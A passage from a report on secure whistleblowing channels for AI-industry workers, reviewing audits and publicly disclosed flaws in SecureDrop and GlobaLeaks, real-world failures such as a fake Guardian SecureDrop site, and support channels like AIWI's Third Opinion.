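| GlobaLeaks | 2026 | ISGroup | All the public code | 1 month, about $3,140 of AI use | 2 high, 12 medium, 14 low, 1 ungraded; 12 denial-of-service; 42 hardening |

### SecureDrop's servers

*DeadDrop/StrongBox Security Assessment* (Czeskis, Mah and colleagues, 2013) was the first review of the system that became SecureDrop. According to the Tow Center, the reviewers spent thirty hours trying to install it and then gave up, although they saw no obvious security flaws. Schneier (2013), in *SecureDrop*, called the problems "largely procedural". But if specialists couldn't install the system, a newspaper's IT department might have left it half-configured, which could expose a source even if the code had no bugs.

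The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) responded by hiring a full-time security expert and promising regular audits. By 2015, iSEC found no high-severity issues. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2015) reported that iSEC's ten findings would all be hard to exploit, and added iSEC's short-term fixes to the next release.

The 2024 audit by Aranguren and colleagues is the largest in the table, and it turned up three vulnerabilities:

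- An administrator could see other administrators' two-factor QR codes by changing a number in a web address (medium).
- A malicious web page could keep logging out a journalist or source who visited it (low).
- A small database on the server accepted commands from any program on the same machine without asking for a password (low).

None of these three flaws would have let a stranger on the internet read the engineer's report. The Freedom of the Press Foundation fixed them in version 2.10.0, and 7ASecurity (2024) checked the fixes.

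SecureDrop gives each journalist a random seven-word passphrase, but Aranguren and colleagues found that someone could bypass this and set a passphrase consisting of the number 11 repeated seven times. This was one of their 15 hardening recommendations, and the project fixed it.

They also recommended full-disk encryption for the servers and rated its absence as medium severity. Encryption would protect the message times and the onion address's private key if the police seized a server that was switched off. However, someone usually has to type in a passphrase whenever an encrypted server restarts, which is awkward for a machine that updates itself at night. 7ASecurity lists only two of the 15 recommendations, on passphrases and on denial-of-service attacks, as fully or partly carried out.

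### The new journalist application

In 2026, the foundation was replacing the program that journalists use to read submissions on the Workstation. Femmer and Sesterhenn examined a pre-release version of the replacement, SecureDrop Inbox.

The auditors' medium-severity finding concerned sd-proxy, the virtual machine that connects the laptop to the server. Suppose a reporter writes back to an engineer to ask whether she is one of the six people who had a draft. An attacker who controlled sd-proxy could already have replaced her public key on the laptop with his own, so the laptop would encrypt the question in a form he could read. He could then encrypt it again with her real key and pass it on without either of them noticing. He could also write to the reporter while pretending to be her.

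Femmer and Sesterhenn thought taking over sd-proxy was probably very difficult. The Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out that the attack would not let attackers recover submissions, and said it planned to change both the proxy and the server in future versions. Attackers could still learn a lot from the replies, though, because a reporter's questions can also identify a source.

One low-severity finding was that the same virtual machine converted all the files a journalist printed in a session, even if they came from different sources. A malicious file that exploited a flaw in LibreOffice, which did the conversion, could have reached the other sources' documents. The foundation moved printing to a separate virtual machine that restarts after each use, and plans to clean documents before printing them.

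X41 D-Sec's *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026) describes the workstation as "a formidable target even for the most advanced attackers". That judgement covers the journalist's laptop, but not the server or the website that sources use.

### What if someone threatens the administrator?

SecureDrop's threat model assumes that its administrators act in good faith. Femmer and Sesterhenn object that someone could coerce an administrator. An administrator could install software that records what sources send, and the journalists probably wouldn't have the technical skill to notice. Journalists have some protection against a dishonest source because they check facts before publishing, but they have no similar protection against a dishonest administrator.

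The two auditors recommend a two-person rule, so that no administrator can make a sensitive change alone. They also suggest keeping administrators' names private so that the administrators are harder to threaten. The foundation called the feedback helpful and said it intended to consider it in a future update to the threat model.

Newsrooms could learn about the risk from an updated threat model, but that wouldn't stop a coerced administrator. A two-person rule could, though many small newsrooms have only one person who understands the system. They might need an outside organisation to approve changes, which would bring back some of the dependence on third parties that SecureDrop is designed to avoid.

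Femmer and Sesterhenn also recommend another audit of the Application Server's code, because a break-in there would do the most damage. A lot has changed since 7ASecurity's audit. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025) reports that in 2025 it rewrote from scratch the part of the server that exchanges data with the journalists' application, and moved the servers to a newer version of Linux. The foundation's reply to their audit responded to the numbered findings but not to the recommendation about the server.

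The auditors' recommendation seems right, because newsrooms still depend on the current server and SecureDrop's policy is to audit major changes before release. The foundation may prefer to save its money for auditing the new protocol, which will replace much of the current design.

### A login that accepted any password

GlobaLeaks had a much more serious flaw in 2013. When someone entered a recipient's email address and the wrong password, version 0.2 counted a failed login but let the person in anyway. An attacker who knew a recipient's address could have read the reports sent to that recipient.

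Heiderich and colleagues reported the flaw as soon as they found it, and the developers began writing a fix within minutes. The testers also found the administrator's password in a log file, and traces of the site in the browser's stored files, which could incriminate a source whose computer the police seized. Even so, the testers thought the number of real vulnerabilities was surprisingly low.

Least Authority's audit the following year found that the server wrote readable files to disk and that attackers could guess receipts. The current design deals with both problems.

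Radically Open Security examined GlobaLeaks' encryption and the separation between hosted organisations in 2019, then reviewed the server code and tested the browser program in 2022. It also looked at how sources and administrators should protect themselves. ISGroup, an Italian security firm, tested GlobaLeaks' defences against attacks from the network in 2024 but did not review the application's code.

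### An audit with language models

ISGroup examined GlobaLeaks again in June 2026, this time to see what a different kind of attacker could find with the help of large language models, AI systems that can read and write code. Ongaro and Fiorillo assumed an attacker with only the public code, a paid account with an AI company, a modest budget and a few days.

The auditors first had the models explore the code one component at a time. They then took 40 categories of weakness from a public catalogue and had a model search the whole codebase for each one. Each search took from about two hours and twenty minutes to nearly seven hours. People then checked every result by reading the code and, where useful, trying the attack.

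After an initial sift, 110 possible problems remained, and the auditors confirmed 29 as vulnerabilities. Another 12 could slow the system down or make it unavailable. The models cost about $3,140, or roughly $77 for each of those 41 findings, not including the human work.

Both high-severity flaws allowed someone to gain or regain control of an account.

The first flaw was in the form for changing a password, which sent the current password to the server, but the server never checked it. If an investigator left her laptop open during lunch, a colleague could set a new password and lock her out. The server would also encrypt her private key with the new password, so the colleague could keep opening every report she was allowed to read.

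The second finding concerned people who had left. If an administrator disabled an investigator's account, the investigator could no longer log in with her password but could still request a password reset. She could then get back in if she could still read email at the registered address and had any recovery key or two-factor code the site required.

### Flaws that could expose a source

Four of the medium-severity findings would have let one recipient take advantage of the others.

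GlobaLeaks lets an investigator mask an attachment so that colleagues can't open it, such as an email showing the name of the engineer who sent the report. A colleague who tried to download the masked email would get an error, but if he exported the whole report as a ZIP file, the server included the email. The audit log didn't record exports, so nobody could have used it to find out who had taken the email.

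The other three flaws involved display names, which recipients can choose. GlobaLeaks can keep a source's name separate from the rest of her report, so that a recipient needs approval from a "custodian" to see it. The custodian's screen showed the requester's display name, but no username or email address. A dishonest recipient could call himself Bob, perhaps with a Cyrillic letter that looks like a B, and the custodian might mistake him for the real Bob and give him the source's name.

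Copying another recipient's name also worked when one recipient gave another access to a report, and when a source chose who should receive her report. Suppose an AI company runs its own GlobaLeaks site, and an engineer's manager is one of the recipients. He copies the ethics officer's name, so when the engineer tries to send her report to the ethics officer, it goes to him.

All four attacks required a dishonest recipient or control of a recipient's account. The password flaw was one way to get that control. A source who left her name off the form and out of her files was at less risk, because neither the custodian nor the ZIP file could reveal a name she hadn't given.

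### Hosted organisations that could affect each other

ISGroup found two medium-severity flaws in the separation between organisations that share a GlobaLeaks server.

One flaw let an attacker bypass restrictions on where recipients could log in from. A regulator, for example, might require its investigators to use Tor or the office network. An attacker who had obtained an investigator's password-reset code could redeem it through another organisation's site on the same server. The software checked that organisation's rules instead of the regulator's, then gave the attacker a session that worked on the regulator's site.

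The other flaw let an administrator at one organisation move a page of questions into the server's shared default questionnaire, so that it appeared on the form of every organisation that used it. The administrator couldn't read the answers this way, but could add a compulsory question asking for the source's name and job title. The engineer would have had no reason to think that anyone except the regulator had written it.

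A third medium-severity flaw let a stranger lock every existing source out of an organisation's site. The software still accepted receipts in an old format, and a single new report with such a receipt made the server treat all of that organisation's receipts as old-style. The server then rejected the receipts it had issued earlier, so the engineer could type her 16-digit receipt correctly and still be unable to read the investigators' questions.

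Ongaro and Fiorillo gave attacks on availability less weight because an operator can repair a broken site but can't make a leaked name secret again. That is a sensible general rule, but a company that wanted to stop an investigation would benefit from cutting off the investigators' sources, and this attack required only one false report.

### Has GlobaLeaks fixed them all?

GlobaLeaks (2026) says that it fixed all the confirmed vulnerabilities as of version 5.0.96, released on 24 June. ISGroup's report, published on 30 July, says only that the project had fixed the most critical ones, and recommends fixing the rest on the normal schedule. ISGroup's work did not include checking the fixes, so the only support for the claim that all of them are fixed is the project's own statement. Installations still running version 5.0.94 have the flaws.

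The two accounts also differ on credit. GlobaLeaks says its users and community also helped identify the 29 vulnerabilities, while ISGroup names the model that first produced each finding.

### Why a decade of audits left 29 vulnerabilities

One reason is that the code kept changing, so some of the flaws may not have existed in 2022. The developers made 2,652 changes to the public code between Radically Open Security's 2022 report and early June 2026, including 183 in May 2026. ISGroup's 2024 test covered the network, so nobody had published an audit of the application's code for nearly four years.

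Even if the code had stayed the same, some flaws would probably have survived. Suppose a program has 40 flaws and each audit has a 30% chance of finding any particular one. After three audits,

40 × 0.7³ ≈ 14

would remain. This assumes that each audit is a fresh chance to find every flaw. If auditors keep missing the same flaw because they search in similar ways, another audit of the same kind may not help much, but a new method could find several at once.

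Both high-severity flaws are easy to miss because each file could look fine on its own. The login code refused disabled accounts, but the password-reset code, in another file, did not. To find the password-change flaw, an auditor had to compare the browser code with the server code. Searching the whole codebase for one type of mistake, as ISGroup did, makes such mismatches easier to find.

Checking the current password is an ordinary precaution, but the check was missing in 2026, a flaw similar to the 2013 login that ignored wrong passwords. A project that has had outside audits for more than a decade should have automated tests for such cases.

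It is unclear how much of the result to credit to the models. Ongaro and Fiorillo had no comparison team working without the models for the same time and money. The models' training data may also have included earlier audits of GlobaLeaks. And the auditors, who each have about twenty years' experience in security, rejected about a quarter of the 110 possible problems as non-vulnerabilities, having already removed others.

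That experience is a reason to doubt ISGroup's suggestion that anyone could now do this. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that how much attackers gain from AI depends largely on their skill, and that unskilled attackers tend to get poor results. The method may help defenders more, because they can search a new version before releasing it. ISGroup recommends doing so at least once a year.

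### Three vulnerabilities against 29

The audits in the table found three vulnerabilities in SecureDrop in 2024 and 29 in GlobaLeaks in 2026. The auditors counted vulnerabilities differently, so these totals don't show that SecureDrop is about ten times as safe.

7ASecurity rated six of its 15 hardening recommendations as medium but left them out of the count of three. ISGroup rated all of its hardening points as informational and listed denial-of-service problems separately. Counting every item rated medium or higher, under any heading, gives 7 for SecureDrop and 17 for GlobaLeaks, which lowers the ratio from nearly ten to about two and a half.

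The severity grades don't match either. X41 uses a standard scoring formula, while ISGroup chose not to lead with a score because it thought a single number couldn't capture things like a source's anonymity. Even one audit's total can be ambiguous, since X41 reported four findings but later downgraded one to informational, leaving three.

The two systems also have different access rules. SecureDrop gives every journalist in a newsroom access to every submission. X41 suggested limiting that access, but recorded this as an informational point. ISGroup rated a GlobaLeaks recipient's ability to open a masked file as a medium-severity vulnerability, because GlobaLeaks was supposed to prevent that access. GlobaLeaks also has hosted organisations, custodians and editable questionnaires, so there are more rules that its code can fail to enforce.

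Femmer and Sesterhenn classed SecureDrop's server-side encryption as an informational point because the server was outside the scope of their audit. However, an attacker could do more damage through this weakness than through any of the vulnerabilities they graded.

The auditors also used different search methods. X41's auditors read the code with help from automated tools that look for known patterns or feed a program unexpected input. Repeating ISGroup's search on SecureDrop might well uncover more than 7ASecurity or X41 found.

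### What auditors don't see

An audit that finds no serious flaws shows only that particular auditors found none in the code they reviewed in the time they had. X41's two auditors had 16 person-days to review about 20,000 lines of new code, including tests, or 1,250 lines per person per day. In that time they also had to examine the laptop's virtual machines and settings. They considered the time sufficient for good coverage, but said that no audit could rule out further weaknesses.

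An audit's agreed scope can exclude known problems. When Cure53 tested SecureDrop at the end of 2013, it left out every problem the University of Washington team had already reported, fixed or not. Someone who read only Cure53's report could have missed a flaw that was still there.

Audits also go out of date quickly. ISGroup reviewed version 5.0.94 of GlobaLeaks, but the project had reached 5.0.99 by the time the report came out. A regulator that installs the newest version gets the fixes, along with new code that the auditors did not review.

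Auditors often test a cleaner installation than the one a source will use. Cure53 tested GlobaLeaks in 2013 on a ready-made virtual machine, at a local address instead of an onion address. X41 received two laptops with everything already installed, and assumed that all honest users follow the instructions. 7ASecurity worked with a demonstration site and a setup resembling a real one. None of the three tested a system in use at a newsroom or regulator, where an administrator might have turned on key escrow, skipped six months of updates or put a filtering service in front of the form.

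Some audits may not have been published. GlobaLeaks advises anyone commissioning an audit to ask beforehand whether they can publish the results, because many auditors later refuse. An operator may therefore mention an audit that outsiders can't read. An engineer would then have no way of knowing its scope, which version was tested or whether anyone fixed the problems.

### An audit is not a certificate

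Operators may also advertise a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The organisation decides which parts of its work the certificate will cover, lists the risks and chooses how to deal with them. An outside body then checks that the organisation follows the standard and its own rules, and regularly rechecks. The assessors don't normally search the organisation's software for bugs line by line.

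Suppose a regulator with such a certificate uses GlobaLeaks 5.0.94. The regulator's rules require an administrator to disable an investigator's account on her last day, and the administrator does so. An assessor would approve, but the investigator could still use the password-reset flaw to get back in. A code auditor could find that flaw, but wouldn't notice if the regulator had forgotten to disable the account.

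Security certification and software audits are both useful, and an organisation can have one without the other. ISGroup holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its own security management, but this does not cover the GlobaLeaks code. Similarly, a hosting company's certificate might cover its data centre but not the regulator's staff or the reporting software. A certificate normally names the organisation, the activities covered and its validity dates. An engineer would need the audit report to find out which version of the software was tested and what the testers found.

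## How these systems fail in use

Auditors read code and test installations prepared for them, but a source has to find the right address, trust a server that its operator may have stopped maintaining, and use a computer that records their activity. Problems have occurred at each of these points. Nearly all the documented cases are weaknesses that somebody noticed, and it is very hard to find proof that any of them exposed a source.

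### A copy of the Guardian's site

In September 2019, a researcher known as Sh1ttyKids found a website imitating the Guardian's SecureDrop. IT Security Guru (2019) reported that the site tried to collect sources' codenames. Anyone with a codename could log in to the real site as that source and read her messages, according to Cyware's *Cybercriminals Target The Guardian With a Fake SecureDrop Site*. The attackers didn't have to break Tor or any encryption.

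The imitation also offered an Android app that supposedly hid the user's location. SonicWall's *An Android spyware that spreads via a clever Phishing Campaign* found that the app was spyware that could carry out 39 commands, including recording calls, reading contacts and taking pictures. When SonicWall ran it, the attackers' server returned an error and the app did nothing more on the network.

Sh1ttyKids told the Guardian, and the copy went offline. Cyware couldn't establish whether the newspaper or the attackers took it down. None of these accounts identifies a source who typed in a codename, but a victim might well not have noticed, because a good imitation could pass her codename to the real site and show her the real replies. A first-time visitor would have even less chance of noticing, and could give her documents directly to the attackers.

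### Checking the address

The Guardian's real address in 2019 was 33y6fjyhs3phzfjj.onion. Few people will remember that, and someone in a hurry may check only the first few characters, which an impostor can copy. Each character has 32 possible values, so matching the first eight takes about

32⁸ ≈ 1.1 trillion attempts,

or around 30 hours at ten million attempts a second. The Intercept once used an address beginning with "intrcept", which almost certainly came from a search of this kind. Matching a whole address is out of reach.

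The Intercept's *SecureDrop Tor Hidden Service Now Uses HTTPS* (2015) describes an extra check, a web certificate that gives sources more assurance that they have reached the real site. The certificate helps only if sources look for it. Readable onion names require less effort from sources. The Guardian's full address now has 56 characters before ".onion", but The Guardian tells visitors to its landing page that they can type theguardian.securedrop.tor.onion instead.

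The Freedom of the Press Foundation keeps a signed list that matches each name to its full address, and Tor Browser automatically downloads updates to the list. According to SecureDrop, this does not reveal to any outside server which site the source wants to visit. The names work only in the desktop version of Tor Browser, and only for organisations in SecureDrop's official directory.

An attacker who alters the landing page can replace the real address with their own, so SecureDrop's *Landing Page* recommends software that alerts the newsroom to changes. A source can also compare the address with the one in the directory. The attacker would then have to tamper with both, or find a source who checks only one, which is probably easier.

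### Servers that miss their updates

In 2024, a programmer looking at newsrooms' SecureDrops noticed that TechCrunch's was running version 2.5.2 when the current version was 2.8.0. He reported this in *Secure Drop protocol* and assumed that newsrooms set these systems up once and never maintain them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Releases* dates version 2.5.2 to February 2023, so the server had missed version 2.6.0, which came out that June with several security improvements.

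His explanation doesn't quite fit, because SecureDrop's servers update themselves every night. Even a forgotten server should have been running a current version. It seems more likely that the updates had stopped working and nobody noticed for months. He knew of no vulnerability that an attacker could have used against the old version, and he reported no sign of a break-in.

A SecureDrop server's version number is visible from outside, so an attacker could use it to look for an easy target. The SecureDrop project can use the same information to find neglected servers. It may remove a SecureDrop from the directory if the software is too old to be secure or the site is unreachable for long periods. Except in emergencies, it tries to give the operator a substantial grace period first, so a listed server may still be out of date.

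Changes to other software can take a neglected system offline. The Tor Project's *v2 onion services deprecation, defending dissent, & domain shadowing* (April 2021) warned that the older, 16-character onion addresses would stop working in Tor Browser that October for security reasons. Sources would no longer be able to reach the submission site of a newsroom that did nothing. If the newsroom switched to a new address, a source who had memorised only the old one would have to find the new one, and an impostor has the best chance of deceiving her during that search.

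Upgrading the servers' operating system used to be another obstacle because an administrator had to reinstall SecureDrop completely. The project automated the 2025 upgrade. SecureDrop's *Ubuntu 24.04 (Noble) migration* (2025) says each server would be offline for up to 30 minutes, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that most upgrades needed no manual action.

A mistake in an automatic upgrade could take down many newsrooms' servers at once. *The point release that upgrades your entire OS* (2025), by one of SecureDrop's engineers, describes how the team limited that risk. Each server generated a random number from one to five, and the team upgraded about a fifth of the Application Servers first, on 22 April. The team found a bug after that round and fixed it before continuing. By 8 May it had released the upgrade to every server, three weeks before support for the old operating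 system ended.

This should help a newsroom with a busy administrator, but it can't help a server that no longer receives updates. Since late 2024, the servers had also been checking themselves for problems that would block the upgrade and notifying administrators of any they found. If the administrator had left, those messages may have gone to an address that nobody read.

### Flaws found between audits

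The Intercept replaced its SecureDrop server in 2017 because of a flaw that had existed for three years, including during iSEC's 2015 audit. SecureDrop's own engineers found it. The installer was supposed to check the digital signature on every piece of software it downloaded, but it skipped three, which Cybersecurity Help's *Remote code execution in SecureDrop* (2017) lists as the Tor program, the Tor keyring and a program that sets the clock.

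To use the flaw, an attacker had to know about it, know when and where a newsroom was installing SecureDrop, and tamper with the newsroom's internet traffic during a window of a few seconds. SecureDrop's lead developer told The Intercept that she had seen no evidence that anyone else knew of it. The Intercept still bought new hardware and generated new keys, which changed its onion address. It copied the existing source accounts to the new server, but advised sources to open new accounts after making contact.

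A more recent flaw was in the program that journalists use on the SecureDrop Workstation. When it downloaded a copy of a reply, it saved the file under a name the server supplied and only afterwards checked whether that name pointed to a forbidden folder. A malicious server could therefore place a file among the programs that start automatically, and so run its own code in sd-app, the virtual machine that stores decrypted reports.

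OSV's *CVE-2025-24888* (2025) rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. An attacker would first have needed control of the newsroom's SecureDrop server, and posing as a source would not have been enough. The project fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1 and knew of no attacks at the time. MITRE's *CVE-2025-24888* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists no exploitation. CISA made that assessment about an hour and a half after publication, so it does not cover the following weeks, when some newsrooms may not yet have updated.

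Breaking into the server doesn't normally give an intruder access to old submissions. With control of the sd-app virtual machine, however, the intruder could have reached submissions that a journalist had already decrypted. sd-app has no internet connection of its own, but it exchanges data with the server through another virtual machine, so the intruder might have been able to send documents out disguised as replies.

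Fourteen months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-35465 Detail* described a similar flaw in the same program. The attacker again needed control of the server, but this time could use a compressed archive to overwrite important files. The developers fixed it in version 0.17.5. They had apparently repaired the first flaw without finding every other place where the program trusted file names from the server. NVD says SecureDrop Inbox, the replacement program, has a more robust fix.

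Other flaws were less useful to an attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-24889* (2025) describes one in the Workstation that could have let someone who controlled one virtual machine take over the machine that keeps the logs, though nobody could exploit it remotely. SecureDrop's *Upgrade from 2.16.0 to 2.16.1* deals with a set-up mistake that may have copied login credentials for restricted onion services to the Monitor Server. This affected only newsrooms that had turned off alerts to journalists and had run the installation command since December 2025.

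### What the source leaves behind

The operator can update its servers but has no control over the engineer's computer. SecureDrop's sample landing page tells sources not to use their employer's network or hardware, or their home network, and recommends the wifi at a library or café. The Guardian also says to keep the screen out of sight of security cameras. An engineer who submits from her own laptop at home therefore takes a risk that SecureDrop advises against.

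A source can leave traces before she reaches the site. If she clicks an onion link in an ordinary browser, the browser may try to look up the address and reveal her interest to the network. SecureDrop therefore requires newsrooms in its directory to print the address as plain text instead of a link. SecureDrop's sample page also warns that regularly checking the newspaper's website or social media can draw attention to a source, who might easily do this while waiting nervously for a story to appear.

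On 24 September 2026, SecureDrop extended its advice for sources to cover AI chatbots. Its *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* tells sources not to use any service linked to their identity while researching, preparing or making a disclosure. It mentions chatbots and logged-in search engines in particular, because prompt and search histories "may be used against you".

If the engineer pastes the evaluation report into a chatbot and asks it to remove anything that could identify her, her account may then contain the report, her reason for editing it and the time. If she works for the company that runs the chatbot, her employer already has that record. Tor doesn't help if she is logged in, because the account identifies her. Running a model on her own offline computer would keep the report from the chatbot company, though it might leave files on the disk.

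SecureDrop gives no example of a source caught through a chatbot, so its warning is about a weakness rather than reported harm. The warning is still one of the more useful ones for people at AI companies, who probably use chatbots all day without thinking about it. Sources will see it on a newspaper's landing page only if the newspaper adds it, but SecureDrop's own guide for sources gives similar advice.

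### Promises the operator doesn't keep

In May 2011, the Wall Street Journal opened SafeHouse, a website for leaked documents. Security researchers found faults in the site's encryption almost immediately. Its terms of use also let the newspaper give information about a source to the police, or to someone else who asked, without telling the source. SafeHouse came before SecureDrop, but a newsroom or regulator could write similar terms today for a system with excellent encryption.

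Some newsrooms later made a smaller version of this mistake with SecureDrop. They told sources they were going to great lengths to protect them, but their landing pages contained third-party trackers. These could record someone reading the instructions in an ordinary browser before installing Tor Browser. SecureDrop's guidance says these newsrooms drew heavy criticism, but doesn't identify any source who was harmed as a result. The SecureDrop directory now refuses landing pages that contain trackers.

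### Inboxes nobody reads

A submission system can also fail because nobody opens a report it has accepted. The Tow Center's *Guide to SecureDrop*, the closest thing to a study of how newsrooms use their inboxes, draws on interviews in early 2016 with twelve journalists and three administrators at ten organisations. People at nine of the ten said SecureDrop was generally valuable for reporting, though not consistently so. Many wouldn't say which stories had come from it or how often this happened.

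The study covered organisations still using SecureDrop and not newsrooms that had given it up, so it probably overstates the system's usefulness. It did find a few places where one technically skilled reporter ran everything and the system went offline when that reporter left. In that case a source at least gets an error message and can go elsewhere, which she wouldn't know to do if the site still worked but nobody checked the inbox.

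Joining the directory makes a newsroom easier to find, but it can also bring in more spam that someone has to read through. SecureDrop offers to remove an organisation from the directory if this becomes a problem, but the newsroom would then lose its readable onion name and an independent place for sources to check its address.

Some platforms, which Di Salvo calls "multi-stakeholder" in his article for GIJN, let a source choose between several news organisations. If she can send her report to three newsrooms, one neglected inbox matters less. On an ordinary SecureDrop, she could first send a short message without the report and wait for an answer, to check whether anyone is reading. This would take an extra visit, which gives anyone watching her connection another chance to notice her.

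Outsiders can't easily judge which inboxes produce stories, because the SecureDrop project advises journalists not to reveal how a leak reached them (Mehta, 2025, *Three years of SecureDrop*). Its main evidence that SecureDrop is useful is that newsrooms keep investing in it and say it helps. This is reasonable evidence, but the Tow Center's interviewees also valued SecureDrop as a sign that they took source protection seriously, so a newsroom might keep paying for it even if very few good documents arrived.

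### Does it protect the journalist better than the source?

Critics object that SecureDrop protects journalists more than sources, who face the greater danger. The older design gave journalists a special offline computer for opening documents, while sources used their own computers and were given only a website and some advice. Critics also point out that few organisations use the system. One counted about 75 in 2025, more than a decade after its launch.

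SecureDrop lets sources connect only through Tor and saves nothing about the visit on their computers. The project encourages sources to use Tails, ideally from a public place, but doesn't require it. Myers, speaking for himself rather than the project, accepts that the system is "clunky" and says that few products could be so strict with their users. According to the Tow Center's guide, the designers deliberately put most of the difficulty on the journalist's side because the source usually has more to lose.

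In SecureDrop, the journalist's offline computer protects sources by keeping their documents away from the internet. The source's own computer and habits remain the least protected part of the system, but a stricter design might not help. If the Guardian accepted documents only from people who had bought a separate laptop and installed Tails, some would give up and send an email instead.

The small number of installations partly reflects how much work each one takes. In early 2016, the Freedom of the Press Foundation estimated that 30 were running, while more than 80 organisations were waiting for help to install one. According to Mehta, the SecureDrop team had seven or eight people in early 2025. Myers hopes the new protocol will make it possible to host more SecureDrops in more places, but newsrooms would still need someone to read the submissions.

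### Why nobody can count the failures

A source whose employer identifies her may never learn how. If an AI company fires an engineer for a disclosure, it might mention only the document log, even if its first clue was her Tor connection or a stolen codename. Prosecutors may likewise rely on whichever evidence is easiest to present. The newspaper that received the disclosure may not know either, or may stay silent to protect other sources.

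The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that submission systems had exposed 20 sources, and that each case had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, the figure would be about one in a million. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is probably much closer to 5% than 50% when the employer, the prosecutor and the newsroom all have reasons to keep quiet. Even a complete list of exposed sources wouldn't give a failure rate, because newsrooms don't publish how many people used their systems safely.

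## Newsrooms and nonprofits that AI workers can reach

The engineer could take her evaluation report to a newspaper, ask an outside expert whether the results are as bad as they look, or talk to a lawyer first. As of late 2026, some newspapers run SecureDrop, and many reporters take tips over Signal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS), a nonprofit project from Berlin, runs Third Opinion, which puts questions to experts. Hush Line, made by the nonprofit Science & Design, hosts tip lines for journalists and lawyers. Psst, another nonprofit, stores reports in an encrypted "safe" and looks for others that match.

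| Channel | Where encryption happens | Tor | What the operator could hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's SecureDrop | On the newspaper's server | Required | Stored submissions and the time of each source's latest message |
| Third Opinion | On AIWI's server, if it still runs standard GlobaLeaks | Required | Questions and replies it hasn't deleted |
| Hush Line | In the source's browser, if JavaScript is on and the recipient has added a key | Suggested | The recipient's account details, and readable messages if the recipient has no key |
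| Psst | Probably as for Hush Line, which its safe builds on | Suggested, if she uses Psst's Hush Line account | Any reports its staff can read, unless legal privilege protects them |
| A newsroom's Signal account | On the source's phone | Not needed | Messages still on the reporter's devices, and the account that sent them |

### Which newsrooms still use SecureDrop?

In 2022, SecureDrop's home page listed the Guardian, the Washington Post, TechCrunch, The Markup, The Intercept and Al Jazeera, several of which report on AI. The Guardian publishes a readable onion name for its SecureDrop and also offers Secure Messaging in its app. Newsrooms can stop using SecureDrop, so an AI worker should look for the newsroom in the current SecureDrop directory and check that its landing page and onion site both load.

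The Intercept once bought a new server to keep its SecureDrop safe, but its page for sources, updated in June 2026, suggests Signal, email and post instead. The page also tells sources to stop using The Intercept's old Signal username, so they have to check that they have the current one.

In *Ask a security trainer*, published on 30 November 2026, the Freedom of the Press Foundation declines to recommend one system for every newsroom, even though it develops SecureDrop. It tells newsrooms to consider their budget, their technical skills, the chance of a legal request and whether sources need to hide their names from reporters. The last consideration matters most for the engineer, because Signal would protect her messages in transit but the reporter could still link them to her account.

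### Asking an expert without sending the document

Third Opinion is for people who aren't yet sure that anything is wrong. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a GlobaLeaks site, reachable only through Tor, that AIWI hosts itself on dedicated servers in Germany. The engineer would use it like this:

1. She opens the form in Tor Browser, or in a Tor window of the Brave browser, and asks a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify her or her employer.
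2. She receives a code for logging back in. AIWI has no way to notify her, so it asks her to check every day or two.
3. AIWI invites her to a call through anonymous calling software. She keeps her camera off and doesn't give her name. Together they refine the question and discuss which experts to ask.
4. AIWI approaches experts with no meaningful ties to her employer. They have to accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
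5. AIWI passes on their answers, which can take several weeks, and relays any follow-up questions.
6. AIWI deletes the conversation when she asks, or after 21 days of inactivity. If she is still worried, it can introduce her to an organisation that offers legal advice.

AIWI gives the example of a worker called Tom, whose company doesn't publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. AIWI helps him ask instead what should decide whether any lab publishes its evaluations, and what other leading labs have done. The engineer could similarly ask how far a company's public summary can differ from its internal results before an outside researcher would worry.

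This works less well for unusual findings. If only one lab has seen a model behave in a certain way, a precise question could identify the lab, while a vague one might get a useless answer. AIWI suggests imagining that a knowledgeable colleague reads the question and tries to work out who asked it. It also recommends that workers disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer.

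The process involves a lot of contact for someone who is trying not to be noticed. AIWI asks people to check for answers every three to five days, which means about four to seven visits over three weeks, in addition to the earlier ones. None of these visits should be from the office. The call also lets AIWI's staff hear the person's voice.

### What could a court get from AIWI?

When AIWI launched Third Opinion, it acknowledged that a court could force it to disclose conversations it had not yet deleted, which is one reason it asks people not to send confidential information. In its *Contact Hub*, a guide to support organisations that was online in July 2026, AIWI also warns people who want help finding an organisation that their conversations with AIWI are not legally privileged and so could come out in later proceedings.

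AI companies have taken legal action against nonprofits. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases, says that OpenAI sent broad subpoenas to more than seven nonprofits in 2025. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI itself received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company it has not named, after campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. A company looking for a source might try the same approach, though neither dispute was about Third Opinion.

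Deletion after 21 days limits what such a company could get. If the engineer last uses the site on 1 March, the conversation should be gone by 22 March, much sooner than under GlobaLeaks' default of 90 days. But an order that arrived while she was still waiting for answers could cover everything. She would be safer asking AIWI to delete the conversation as soon as she finishes.

Some of these terms may have changed. In July 2026, AIWI still offered Third Opinion and still told people not to disclose sensitive information (*Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*). The 21-day limit comes from a 2025 description, so the engineer would need to confirm it before relying on it. AIWI was still active in October, when its founder, Karl Koch, wrote about OpenAI's latest firings in Fortune (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

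The July page also calls the tool "end-to-end encrypted". Standard GlobaLeaks encrypts on the server, so AIWI may have changed the software or may mean only that the connection is encrypted. The engineer should assume that anyone who controls the server can read her question as it arrives.

It is also unclear which organisation AIWI now belongs to. In 2025 it was a project of Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German nonprofit, but the Civic Tech Field Guide's March 2026 entry, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)*, lists Psst as AIWI's parent. A court order would go to whoever legally controls the data, so AIWI ought to state clearly who that is.

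### Hush Line's hosted tip lines

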